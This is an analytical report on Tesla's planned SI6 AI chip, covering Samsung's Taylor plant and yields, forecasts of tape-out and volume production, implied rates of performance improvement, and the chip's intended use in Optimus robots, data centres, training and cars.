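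If the package held two processors, each would need only 40 times SI4's performance, the gain already promised for SI5 in the slides, so Tesla could reach 80 times by putting two SI5s side by side. Musk's post of March 2026 suggests a single processor, because he hoped that one SI6 in half a reticle would match a pair of SI5s. But he wrote it more than seven months before the slides became public, and Tesla may have changed the design since.

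### The plant in Taylor

Samsung began building the Taylor plant in 2022 and planned to produce 4 nm chips there by the end of 2024, but it could not find enough customers, and construction stalled through 2024 and into 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that equipment began to arrive in April 2026 and that the goal is about 50,000 wafers a month. Tesla's reported request for 40,000 would use four-fifths of that capacity.

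SI5 will be the first Tesla chip made at Samsung's Taylor plant, although Musk had originally reserved the plant for SI6. In July a Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn that SI5 had reached tape-out for production there on the company's latest 2 nm process. He deleted the post after journalists noticed it (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*), and Samsung declined to comment.

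Reports disagree about what has happened since. Farooqui (2026), in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*, reported in mid-September that production had started ahead of schedule. But Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026), relaying a Korea Herald report on 9 November, said trial operations were expected to begin only in mid-to-late December. Samsung was still installing machines and recruiting engineers. The reports could both be true if Samsung ran a few wafers through part of the line in September and will test the whole line in December. A company spokesperson confirmed in late October that the plant should be fully operational by the end of the year. Samsung plans to increase production in 2027 and to build a second plant on the site, with volume production from 2030.

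The plant will need good yields as well as working machines. Samsung has made 2 nm chips in South Korea since 2025. In July, Nam reported a market assumption that their yield had passed 60%, but in August Tom's Hardware put it at about 55%, too low for Samsung to run the process at a profit. No yield figure for the Taylor plant is public.

These percentages mean little without the size of the chip. If the 55% is for a phone processor of one square centimetre, a half-reticle chip, with 4.3 times that area and the same rate of random defects, would have a yield of 0.55 to the power of 4.3, or about 8%. The table shows what that would mean for SI6, assuming about 130 chips per wafer and the reported wafer price of $20,000.

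| Yield of SI6 | Working chips per wafer | Wafer cost per working chip | Chips a month from 16,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10 | $2,000 | 160,000 |
| 55% | 72 | $280 | 1.1 million |
| 65% | 85 | $235 | 1.4 million |

Samsung would be unlikely to begin volume production at an 8% yield, and Tesla could still use many defective chips by switching off the faulty part. But a yield that is tolerable for phone chips could make SI6 too expensive for a mass-produced robot. The costs in the table also exclude memory, packaging and testing.

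*Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) describes yields and steady output at Taylor as critical to delivering SI5 on time and to possible 2 nm orders from the chip company Broadcom. Those orders could make Tesla a much less important customer. In July, *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom* (Kim, 2026) reported that Samsung had won a Broadcom contract worth more than $200 billion, about twelve times the value of Tesla's. If Samsung uses Taylor for some of that work, Tesla may find it harder to get its extra wafers.

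### Two foundries for SI5, one for SI6

When Musk announced the Samsung contract in July 2025, he said TSMC would make SI5 and Samsung would make SI6. By October he had decided that both companies would make SI5. He told investors that he wanted more SI5 chips than Tesla's cars and robots could use, since any surplus could go into data centres. A second foundry also protects Tesla if the first has production problems, and helps it negotiate on price.

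The second version takes a lot of extra work. A chip design begins as a description of its logic, which is the same for both foundries. Engineers then turn that description into a separate physical layout of transistors and wires for each foundry, using its building blocks and spacing rules. Nam reports that Musk said the two versions of SI5 will differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently". Each version also needs its own set of masks, the patterned plates used to project the layout onto the silicon. At these nodes, a set costs tens of millions of dollars.

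According to the caption in Nam, the "KR" marked on the SI5 sample in Musk's April photograph means that it was made in Korea. TSMC may still have made the silicon, because chipmakers often mark a package with the country of assembly, and several packaging companies have factories in Korea.

Tesla has not explained why SI6 has only one foundry. The most likely reason is its contract with Samsung, which commits it to buying a large number of chips whether or not another company could also make them. Using one foundry also means Tesla doesn't have to produce a second layout while SI6 is still being designed. But a delay at Samsung would also delay SI6, and Electrek has already attributed one SI6 delay to Samsung's 2 nm schedule.

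On the July 2026 earnings call, Tesla's head of supply chain said that future projects would make considerable use of Samsung's plant, according to 황. But Tesla could still add TSMC later, as it added Samsung for SI5.

### Terafab

Tesla also wants to make chips itself. It and SpaceX are planning a plant called Terafab in Grimes County, Texas, to produce and package processors and memory. At the shareholder meeting in December 2026, Musk set a target of June 2027 for the first test chips and the end of 2028 for volume production, if all goes well, 凤凰网科技 reports. Tesla plans to try out machines and processes first at a smaller research plant, which has been under construction at its Austin factory since April.

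Intel is also involved, according to EVWire, a minor trade site. It describes a pilot line of 3,000 wafers a month and reports that chip production could start by 2029, later than Musk's target. The pilot line would have 6% of the capacity Samsung is aiming for in Taylor. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s AI Hardware Push* gives a target of 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month for the full plant, two to four times Samsung's target for Taylor.

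Outlook Business expected Terafab to make both SI5 and SI6, but the roadmap slides, which are more recent, assign SI6 to Samsung. 快科技 finds it notable that Tesla does not plan to make the chip at Terafab in the 2030s on Intel's 14A process, which is more advanced than 2 nm. Moving SI6 there would require another new layout, and the Samsung contract runs until the end of 2033.

Terafab's schedule is another reason to keep SI6 at Samsung. Samsung has made chips for decades, yet its Taylor plant will have taken about five years from the start of construction to volume production. A shortage of customers partly explains that, but Tesla has never run a chip plant of any size. *테슬라 반도체 로드맵 '수정'* (고, 2026) reported on 7 December that Terafab was running late and that Samsung stood to gain. Samsung is also keeping its orders for SI4 now that Tesla has dropped AI4.5, so it could make three generations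 of Tesla's chips before Terafab makes any in volume.

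## When SI6 could arrive

In November 2025 Musk aimed for volume production of SI6 in mid-2028, and in March 2026 he hoped for a tape-out that December. The reports of the roadmap slides contain no date from Tesla. If SI6 gets from tape-out to volume production as quickly as Tesla plans for SI5, production could begin around the start of 2028, but SI5's delays make the second half of 2028 or 2029 more realistic.

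### From a finished design to a finished product

After a tape-out, Tesla still has no chips to use. According to Nam, the foundry then checks the design, makes the masks and processes wafers to produce engineering samples, which the customer tests before volume production starts. At the most advanced nodes, processing the wafers alone usually takes three months or more because each wafer goes through over a thousand steps.

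If engineers find a fault during testing that software can't work around, they have to correct the layout, order new masks and wait for another batch of wafers, which can easily take half a year.

A car-grade AI chip usually takes 12 to 18 months to go from tape-out to volume production, according to Electrek's *Tesla taped out AI5 chip, Musk says* (2026). Tesla then needs a stock of chips before it can put them in a product. For SI5, it has said it needs several hundred thousand finished boards beside the production line before it can switch its car factories to the new chip, according to the same article.

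### The published dates

The earliest forecasts followed the Samsung contract of July 2025. The Korean business site The Investor, cited by TrendForce, forecast that SI6 production would start in 2027 or 2028 and continue through 2033. Analysts cited in TrendForce's *Tesla Taps Samsung for A16 Chips* expected volume production in 2028 and peak output between 2029 and 2032.

Musk gave the mid-2028 target in a post on X in November 2025. Later that month, Baldassari reported in *Musk says Tesla nears AI5 chip tape out, starting work on AI6* that Tesla was only beginning to work on the chip. In January 2026, according to Electrek, Musk wrote that SI6 was in its early stages and that Tesla was "aiming for a 9 month design cycle" for its future chips.

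He didn't say when the nine months start or end. Nine months after SI5's tape-out on 15 April 2026 is mid-January 2027, so a December tape-out for SI6 would be slightly early. Work on SI6 began in November 2025, so measured from then, the cycle would be about 13 months. Neither figure includes manufacturing.

Musk said Tesla might finalise the SI6 design, a step called tape-out, in December "with some luck and acceleration using AI", Jin (2026) reported on 19 March in *Musk says Tesla may ‘tape out’ next-generation AI6 chips in December*. He has apparently not updated the target since. SI6 was still in engineering reviews in June, according to IT之家, and Tesla had not announced a tape-out by early December.

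A week before Musk's post, the press had reported a delay of about six months to a test run that included SI6. The run was to use a multi-project wafer, on which several customers test their designs and share the cost of masks. Electrek's *Tesla AI6 chip delayed ~6 months as Samsung 2nm production slips* attributed the delay to Samsung's production line. Nystedt (2026), also summarising a press report, wrote that Tesla had cancelled the run for unknown reasons. The South Korean startup DeepX was also affected. Digital Today reported that it had expected volume production of a chip in the second quarter of 2027, and now expects to start quality tests in the third quarter at the earliest.

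It matters which company caused the delay because a weakness in Samsung's process could hold up SI6 again. But the delay may have happened simply because Tesla's test design wasn't ready.

Electrek concluded that volume production of SI6 could start no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2027. If that includes a six-month delay, the original date was the second quarter of 2027. That is a year before Musk's own target and the same quarter in which Tesla now plans to start SI5, so the original schedule was probably never realistic. Musk set his December target after the delay became public, so the target presumably accounts for the delay.

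Another early date reported for SI6 probably refers to SI5. On 18 March the head of Samsung's foundry business, Han Jin-man, told shareholders that volume production of Tesla's chips in Texas would start in the second half of 2027. *Samsung Elec plans to produce Tesla chips starting late 2027* (Jin and Yang, 2026) did not specify the chip, but SamMobile (2026) took it to be the one in the Samsung contract, SI6. Electrek (2026) explained in July that the industry had assumed Samsung's 2 nm line was for SI6, but SI5 will use that line first.

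In June, IT之家 estimated that SI6 would arrive in the second half of 2028. It applied the nine-month cycle to SI5, which it expected to reach volume production in the second half of 2027. Tesla's current target for SI5 is the second quarter of 2027, which would put SI6 in the first quarter of 2028 by the same method. Both estimates assume that Tesla can start volume production of a new chip as often as it can finish a design.

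The latest forecast, 2029 to 2030, comes from Tom's Hardware's article about the roadmap. ServerNews presents it as part of Tom's Hardware's comparison between SI6 and Nvidia's Rubin, and 快科技 repeats it when discussing which Samsung process SI6 might use. Neither explains the date or attributes it to Tesla or the slides, so it is probably Tom's Hardware's own estimate.

| Published | Source of the date | Date for SI6 | Milestone |
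|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The Investor | 2027 to 2028 | Start of production |
| 2025 | Analysts cited by TrendForce | 2028 | Volume production |
| November 2025 | Musk | Mid-2028 | Volume production |
| March 2026 | Electrek | Late 2027 at the earliest | Volume production |
| March 2026 | Musk | December 2026 | Tape-out |
| June 2026 | IT之家 | Second half of 2028 | Start of production |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | 2029 to 2030 | Launch |

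### How SI5's dates moved

SI5 is the best test of these forecasts because Tesla has already taken it through design and tape-out. When Musk announced the tape-out, TechNode (2026) reported that volume production would follow about a year later, in 2027. That is still the plan, although the earlier promises were very different. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027.

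| Date | Statement or event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Musk promises SI5 in cars in the second half of 2025 | Electrek |
| July 2025 | Musk calls the design finished | Electrek |
| November 2025 | Musk expects samples and a few units in 2026, volume production in 2027 | TrendForce |
| January 2026 | Musk calls the design "almost done" | Electrek |
| April 2026 | Musk announces the tape-out | TechNode |
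| June 2026 | A press report gives the second half of 2027 for volume production | IT之家 |
| July 2026 | Musk expects volume production around mid-2027 | 황 |
| December 2026 | Tesla's target is the second quarter of 2027 | EconoTimes |

In June 2024, Musk promised that SI5 would be in cars in 13 to 18 months. If the current plan holds, volume production will come 34 to 36 months after that promise, a slip of 16 to 23 months. This understates the delay, because the current target is only for production, not for chips in cars.

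Nearly all of SI5's delay came during design. In November 2025, five months before the tape-out, Tesla moved volume production to mid-2027, and Musk has kept roughly to that date for more than a year. This is encouraging for SI5 but less so for SI6, which was still in design when Tesla last reported on it.

### Applying SI5's schedule to SI6

EconoTimes reports that Tesla's roadmap put SI5's final tape-out in April 2026 and the start of volume production 12 months later, in April 2027. If production starts at the end of the second quarter instead, the gap will be about 14 months. Both gaps are at the short end of the usual 12 to 18 months, and Tesla has not yet achieved either.

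The true gap may be longer. Tesla must have sent the design of Musk's April sample to a foundry around the start of the year. SI5 will need at least 15 months from then. Musk didn't specify whether his December target for SI6 was for a trial version or the final one.

Samsung's version of SI5 is the closer precedent because SI6 will use the same plant and a similar process. The tape-out of Samsung's SI5 became public in July 2026. If Han meant SI5 when he promised production in the second half of 2027, the gap between tape-out and production at Samsung will be 12 to 17 months.

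The table applies these gaps to three possible tape-out dates for SI6. December 2026 is Musk's target, and the other two dates show the effect of a delay.

| Tape-out of SI6 | Volume production after 12 months | After 14 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | December 2027 | February 2028 | June 2028 |
| June 2027 | June 2028 | August 2028 | December 2028 |
| December 2027 | December 2028 | February 2029 | June 2029 |

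Musk's two dates for SI6 are compatible, since a tape-out in December 2026 would lead to volume production in mid-2028 if the remaining work took 18 months. That schedule leaves some time to correct the design, but not enough for a late tape-out followed by a long round of tests.

If SI6 slipped 16 to 23 months past Musk's mid-2028 target, matching SI5's delay, volume production would start between October 2029 and May 2030. This agrees with Tom's Hardware's estimate, although neither secondhand account of that estimate mentions such a calculation. One chip's delay is too little evidence for a firm forecast, but a start in 2029 or 2030 would not be unusually late for Tesla.

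### Reasons for a faster or slower schedule

SI6 should be easier to develop than SI5. Teslarati reports that Musk plans to keep the same process and half-reticle size. That would let Tesla reuse many circuits it has already tested in SI5. The Taylor plant will probably have been making SI5 for months by the time SI6 wafers arrive in volume. Samsung's engineers can use that time to find the causes of defects, and what they learn would help with SI6.

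AI tools could shorten the design work, as Musk hopes. Much of that work is verification, in which engineers simulate the circuits to find errors. AI agents can write and run these tests around the clock, but they can't shorten the time a wafer spends in the plant. If design takes 12 months and everything after it takes another 12 to 18, halving the design time would still leave a total of 18 to 24 months, down from 24 to 30.

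SI6's new memory system makes a nine-month development cycle less plausible. IT之家 describes the change as a complete overhaul of how the processor handles computation and memory, so Tesla can't just copy those parts from SI5. Electrek calls a nine-month cycle unheard of for a major redesign.

Samsung's process is also new, and its Taylor plant has already been delayed. In March 2026, TrendForce's *Delay at Samsung’s Taylor Reportedly Slips Mass Production to 2027* (2026) cited a Korean report that full-scale production at the plant would not begin until early 2027. A further delay would affect SI5 first, but it would also leave Samsung with less experience with the process when SI6 arrived.

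SI6 needs additional tests before it can be used in cars. Under AEC-Q100, the car industry's usual standard for chips, a manufacturer runs samples from three production batches at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. Other samples are repeatedly heated and cooled. If too many fail, engineers have to find the cause and test again. Tesla must also show that the complete computer and its software respond safely when a part fails. These steps matter less for the robots and data centres that Musk wants to supply first, so SI6 could be in use well before it appears in a car.

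Musk has also mentioned an intermediate version, SI6.5, which IT之家 reports would have the same kind of on-chip memory. It has no published date. If Tesla taped out SI6 in December 2026 and kept to nine months between tape-outs, it would tape out SI6.5 in September 2027, before SI6 reached volume production. That could help SI6, because engineers could leave unfinished features for SI6.5. But if SI6 fell far behind, Tesla might skip it and wait for SI6.5.

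### The implied rate of improvement

The arrival date also determines how fast Tesla's chips would be improving. If the gain accumulates at a steady rate, the time in which performance doubles is

doubling time = months between the two chips ÷ log₂(gain)

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the gain, so a 16-fold gain takes four doublings and an 80-fold gain takes 6.3. Tesla began delivering cars with SI4 in early 2023.

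| SI6 arrives in | Months after SI4 | Doubling time for an 80-fold gain | For 20-fold | For 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2028 | 60 | 9.5 months | 14 months | 15 months |
| Early 2029 | 72 | 11 months | 17 months | 18 months |
| Early 2030 | 84 | 13 months | 19 months | 21 months |

*Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023), from the research institute Epoch AI, found that the rate of 32-bit arithmetic doubled about every 2.3 years across 47 processors from 2010 to 2023. Switching to numbers with fewer bits brought a large additional gain. Even a 16-fold gain by early 2030 would outpace the 32-bit trend, but Tesla may also be benefiting from the use of shorter numbers.

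For comparison, Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in late 2022, performs just under 2,000 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format, and Rubin, four years later, performs 17,500 trillion in the same format. That is nearly a ninefold gain, or a doubling about every 15 months. Rubin has two large pieces of silicon and the H100 has one, so the gain for the same area of silicon is about 4.4-fold, or a doubling about every 22 months.

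If Tesla had matched Nvidia's 22-month doubling time since SI4 and also made the chip 1.65 times as large, as the half-reticle plan suggests, SI6 would have about 15 times SI4's raw compute in early 2029 and 22 times in early 2030. The 16-fold to 20-fold gain in raw compute implied by Musk's figures is therefore ordinary progress for a chip arriving in those years, whereas an 80-fold gain would be much faster than usual.

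The final doubling, from SI5 to SI6, would be much faster than Nvidia's pace for the same area of silicon if SI6 followed SI5 by nine months. It would roughly match Nvidia's pace if SI6 arrived in early 2029, and would be slower if SI6 arrived in early 2030, almost three years after SI5.

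## What SI6 is meant to run: robots, data centres and cars

Tesla intends SI6 mainly for Optimus robots and data centres. Cars may get it later, but Musk has not committed to that. He described the plan most clearly in a post on X on 18 January 2026, quoted in Tesla North's *Elon Musk*. He wrote that SI4 alone would make cars far safer than human drivers, that SI5 would make them "almost perfect" and greatly improve Optimus, and that "AI6 will be for Optimus and data centers." He reserved the next chip, which he called AI7 or Dojo 3, for computing in space.

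The plan has changed several times:

| Date | SI5 | SI6 | Dojo 3 (D3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Inference and some training | Inference and some training | Dojo project closed |
| January 2026 | Cars and Optimus | Optimus and data centres | Computing in space |
| June 2026 | Optimus and training clusters before cars | Optimus and training clusters before cars | Not mentioned |
| November 2026 (roadmap slides) | Inference | Inference | Training |
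| December 2026 | Optimus first, cars some years later | Perhaps cars, after SI5 | Training |

Some reports give SI6 a wider range of possible uses. In June IT之家 listed robotaxis, private cars, Optimus and data centres in space, and in October HardverFokusz named self-driving and Optimus. Musk's own remarks indicate which products would get the chip first.

### Robots

Musk has named Optimus as a use for SI6 more consistently than any other product, but the first robots Tesla makes in large numbers will probably run on SI5. IT之家 reports that Optimus will get SI5 before Tesla's cars do. Musk expects volume production of a useful robot around the fourth quarter of 2027, about half a year after volume production of SI5. SI6 will arrive in 2028 at the earliest, in time for a later version of Optimus or an upgrade.

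Tesla is starting up a production line in Fremont, California, that is eventually meant to make a million robots a year, and has begun building a much larger factory in Austin. According to 凤凰网科技, Musk expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, at first for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he also said Optimus could reach homes in about a year, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to start in industry.

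Tesla's robots face obstacles besides the chip. Musk told shareholders that demonstrating a robot is fairly easy, but making one that works reliably for long periods without engineers beside it is hard, according to 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026). He named the hands, reliability and the supply of parts as the main limits on production. A faster chip might help a robot use its hands more skilfully, but it wouldn't make them more durable.

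Musk also argued at the meeting that existing chip suppliers can't make enough for Optimus in the long run, but supply is not a near-term problem for SI6. Even at a yield of 8%, Tesla's original order from Samsung would supply nearly 2 million SI6 chips a year. With one chip per robot, the Fremont line at full capacity would need a million. Tesla would have to build far more robots, or find other uses for the chip, to use its whole order.

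#### Why the robot needs its own chip

A robot could in principle send its camera images to a data centre and wait for instructions, which would save battery power and let it use a much larger network. The trouble is the delay. A standing robot is unstable, and a small lean grows quickly unless the robot corrects it. If its ankles are rigid hinges and its weight is concentrated at a height h above them, then from a standing start

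lean after t seconds ≈ starting lean × cosh(t × √(g ÷ h))

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. With the weight one metre up, a lean of 3 degrees becomes 3.1 degrees after a tenth of a second, 7.5 after half a second and more than 30 after a full second. A good wireless connection answers within a tenth of a second, but one that drops out for a second could leave the robot on the floor.

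A small processor could handle balance. Recognising that a person has stepped in front of a moving arm takes a neural network, which must also keep working when the connection drops. Slower work, such as planning how to tidy a room or holding a conversation, could run in a data centre. SI6's large memory suggests that Tesla wants the robot to do much of this itself, but the company has not explained how it will divide the work.

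Musk claimed in July 2026 that SI6 would be the world's most powerful chip for use inside devices, Jin reports. He didn't say how he measured "most powerful", and for a robot the limit on power consumption matters at least as much as peak speed. In 2028 or later, SI6 may also have to compete with a successor to Nvidia's Thor, so Musk's claim is a forecast about two unfinished products, and he knows only SI6 well.

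### Training and data centres

Tesla once planned a separate family of training chips called Dojo. The original design joined 25 D1 processors into a single wafer-sized unit. According to ServerNews, the unit relied on 11 GB of on-chip SRAM.

In August 2025 Tesla closed the Dojo project and disbanded the team. *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown, pivots to "space-based AI compute"* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the project's leader, Peter Bannon, had left and that about 20 engineers had gone to DensityAI, a startup founded by Dojo's former head, Ganesh Venkataramanan. Bannon and Venkataramanan had both presented the HW3 chip in 2019.

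Musk wrote on X that Tesla should not split its resources between two very different chip designs. He expected SI5, SI6 and their successors to be excellent for inference and "at least pretty good for training". He added that Dojo 3 arguably continued as a large number of SI6 chips on a single board.

Five months later he revived Dojo 3 as a separate chip. He said SI5's design was in good shape, so engineers were presumably free for other work. The roadmap slides of November 2026 make the division explicit.

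#### What training demands

During inference, data passes through the network once, from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The chip uses this result, called the weight's gradient, to adjust the weight slightly before moving on to new examples. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on an example takes about three times as much as inference.

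The difference in memory is larger. Inference needs one byte for each 8-bit weight, but a common training method needs 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that steady its adjustments.

| For a network with 10 billion weights | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per example, with 1,000 image patches | 20 trillion operations | About 60 trillion operations |
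| Memory for weights and related numbers | 10 GB | 160 GB |
| Results of each layer | Needed only briefly | Kept until the backward pass |
| Data each chip sends to others | None, if the network fits on one chip | About 40 GB per adjustment |

One SI6, with its planned 144 GB, could easily run this network but could not train it by this method. Tesla could spread the weights and related numbers over several chips, as data centres routinely do. The old Dojo design would have needed 15 of its wafer-sized units to hold all these numbers in SRAM, which helps explain why Tesla chose stacked memory for D3.

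Training on many chips also requires fast connections between them. Each chip usually works on different examples, and all of them must combine their gradients before they adjust the weights. If each SI6 handled 32 examples at a time at 4,000 TOPS, the arithmetic would take about half a second. Sending 40 GB of gradient data over an ordinary data-centre link of 50 GB a second would take 0.8 seconds, longer than the arithmetic, although the chips can do part of both at once. Nvidia's Rubin has direct links that carry 1,800 GB a second in each direction and could send the same data in about 0.02 seconds.

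Tesla has not disclosed how SI6 chips will connect to one another. Putting many of them on one board, as Musk suggested in 2025, would make the connections shorter and cheaper. But the circuits for fast links take up space on the chip and use power, and a robot with a single chip would not need them.

Number formats could be another obstacle. Gradients are often tiny, and a format with few possible values may round them to zero. Engineers therefore often train models with 16-bit numbers, or with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a wider range than the 8-bit integers HW3 used. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether SI6 will support either format.

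#### D3

According to the slides, Tesla will assemble D3's chiplets and HBM using 2.5D and 3D packaging. In 2.5D packaging, the pieces sit side by side on a base with very fine wiring, and in 3D packaging they are stacked. Both methods allow far more connections than a circuit board, which suits a chip that must move large amounts of data to memory and to neighbouring chips.

Tesla has published no speed or date for D3, so it is unclear whether it will be ready when SI6 is. Its purpose has also shifted. In January Musk described it as a chip for space, but the slides list it for training, and at the December shareholder meeting he said Terafab would support training projects such as Dojo 3.

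#### SI6's part in training

Even if D3 adjusts the weights during training, SI6 could do much of the remaining work. According to Tesla North, Musk said in February 2026 that "most of training is inference for the purpose of training" and that SI5 and SI6 would therefore suit most training work.

Whether he is right depends on the training method. When a network learns to imitate recorded human driving, each example goes through one forward pass and one backward pass, and the forward pass is a third of the arithmetic. When it learns by trial and error, it first makes many attempts in a simulator, all of which are inference. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, ten attempts take ten units. Learning from only the best attempt takes three more, so inference makes up 77% of the total. If the network learns from all ten, the learning takes 30 units and inference's share falls to 25%.

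Musk's argument fits Tesla's plans for Optimus better than it fits training by imitation. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company is setting up an "Optimus Academy", where robots start with data from humans and then practise repeatedly in simulation and in the real world. Data centres also use inference to label recorded video and test new software on data from past journeys before Tesla sends it to cars.

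Tesla firmly plans to use SI6 in data centres, but the chip's role in training is less certain. In June IT之家 reported that new chips would go into the supercomputers that train Tesla's networks before going into cars, and Jacobs also expected SI6 to do large-scale training. The more recent slides describe it as an inference chip. Most likely, SI6 will run the attempts and tests while D3 adjusts the weights, with Nvidia's processors doing D3's job until it is ready.

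Tesla could also use Nvidia's processors for all of it. Musk says the company has about ten times as much training capacity as all other carmakers combined, and it built that capacity without SI6.

#### Computing in orbit

Musk made his February remark while discussing a SpaceX proposal for up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. He said SI5 and SI6 would be "fine for space at the low GW/year scale", meaning launches of a few gigawatts of computing equipment a year, and Dojo 3 would be for more than 10 gigawatts. At 500 watts per chip, one gigawatt would be 2 million chips. ServerNews expects at least some versions of D3 to resist radiation, but the reports mention no such version of SI6. Jacobs points out that cooling dense computing hardware in a vacuum is an unsolved problem and repairs would be difficult.

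### Cars

At the December meeting Musk said SI4 would stay in Tesla's cars for some years. Tesla would then move gradually to SI5, and perhaps later to SI6 and SI7, because SI4's manufacturing process is relatively old. IT之家 quotes him as "very confident" that SI4 can make driving ten times as safe as human driving, and eventually perhaps a hundred times. If he is right, Tesla has no urgent need for SI6 in its cars and can use its newest chips in robots.

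Some evidence supports his view. Tesla already runs driverless robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and its current cars use SI4. 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) relays Tesla's figures of 10 million driverless miles by December and no injuries between 22 January and 18 October.

That record is good but too short to establish a tenfold improvement. American drivers have roughly one injury crash for every 2 million miles, or about five in 10 million. If the robotaxis' true rate were three in 10 million miles, they would still have about a 5% chance of driving that distance without one. The record therefore suggests that they are safer than average drivers, perhaps by a factor of 1.7 or more. By the same reasoning, supporting a factor of ten would take about 60 million miles without an injury. The figures are also Tesla's own and come from a small number of cities, and the period without injuries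 covers fewer than 10 million miles.

Tesla reports that cars using its driver-assistance software have one-ninth as many major accidents as the American average. This figure is less useful for judging the chip because a human driver is watching and can take over. The average also includes old cars without automatic braking.

#### The precedent of HW3

When Tesla introduced an earlier driving computer, HW3, in 2019, it said the hardware was sufficient for full self-driving. Some owners paid $8,000 to $15,000 for the software, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). In April 2026 Musk admitted that HW3 could not run the unsupervised version, in which nobody has to watch the road. About 4 million cars have HW3.

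Musk named memory bandwidth as the problem, not arithmetic speed. HW3 has only an eighth of SI4's effective bandwidth. *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) reports that in December Musk said it should have had a third and blamed a controller fault. The article is a weak source, written with AI tools, but the one-third figure is close to Patel and Kostovic's estimate that SI4 has 3.3 times HW3's bandwidth.

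The fault greatly reduces the size of the network a car can use. If SI4 reads 224 GB a second and the network has to read all its weights 30 times a second, the weights can take up at most 7.5 GB. At a third of that bandwidth the limit would be 2.5 GB, and at an eighth it is 0.9 GB. HW3's official rating of 72 TOPS per chip did not reflect this limit.

Tesla has better evidence that SI4 is enough for self-driving than it had for HW3 in 2019, because it now has driverless cars on public roads and not just a prediction. But success in eight cities does not guarantee that the same computer will be enough everywhere. Musk said in January that getting a self-driving system to 99% is easy but that the rare situations beyond that are very hard. A larger network may handle more of them, and his promise that SI5 will make cars "almost perfect" implies that more computing still helps.

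Engineers can also make a network more efficient, as Tesla has done repeatedly on SI4. The disagreement is therefore about whether efficiency gains will outpace the extra computing needed to handle the remaining situations. Tesla has a commercial reason to be optimistic, since cars with SI4 would be harder to sell if it said they needed a better computer.

*Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI expects unsupervised driving in customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027. That would be a stronger test of SI4 than the robotaxis, because customers drive in many more places. Version 15 of the software, which Tesla began sending to cars on 21 November, still requires the driver to pay attention.

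#### Upgrades for existing owners

Tesla has not firmly offered any owner a newer chip. In April Musk suggested that small factories could replace the computers and cameras in HW3 cars. By July Tesla had given no timetable, and Musk mentioned computers still in development, rather than SI4, as possible replacements, according to Haberler's *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026). On the October earnings call, Tesla skipped a question about free upgrades that shareholders had ranked fifth, but answered lower-ranked ones.

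In December a shareholder asked whether HW3 owners could transfer their FSD purchase to a new car and get a discount. Musk said yes but gave no amount, date or conditions. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners*, notes that the transfer programme ended on 31 March, according to Tesla's website. Schock thinks the plan to replace HW3 computers will almost certainly not go ahead, and expects those owners to get a reduced version of the software that still needs supervision.

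The only hint of an upgrade for cars with SI4 came when Musk answered a Cybertruck owner. 财联社 reports that he discussed a possible path from SI4 to SI5, SI6 or even SI7, but gave no plan, price or date. Tesla would have to make the new computer work with the car's existing cameras, wiring and cooling. The SI4 computer is labelled for up to 160 watts, while a single SI5 may draw 250 or more, so a replacement might have to run below full speed.
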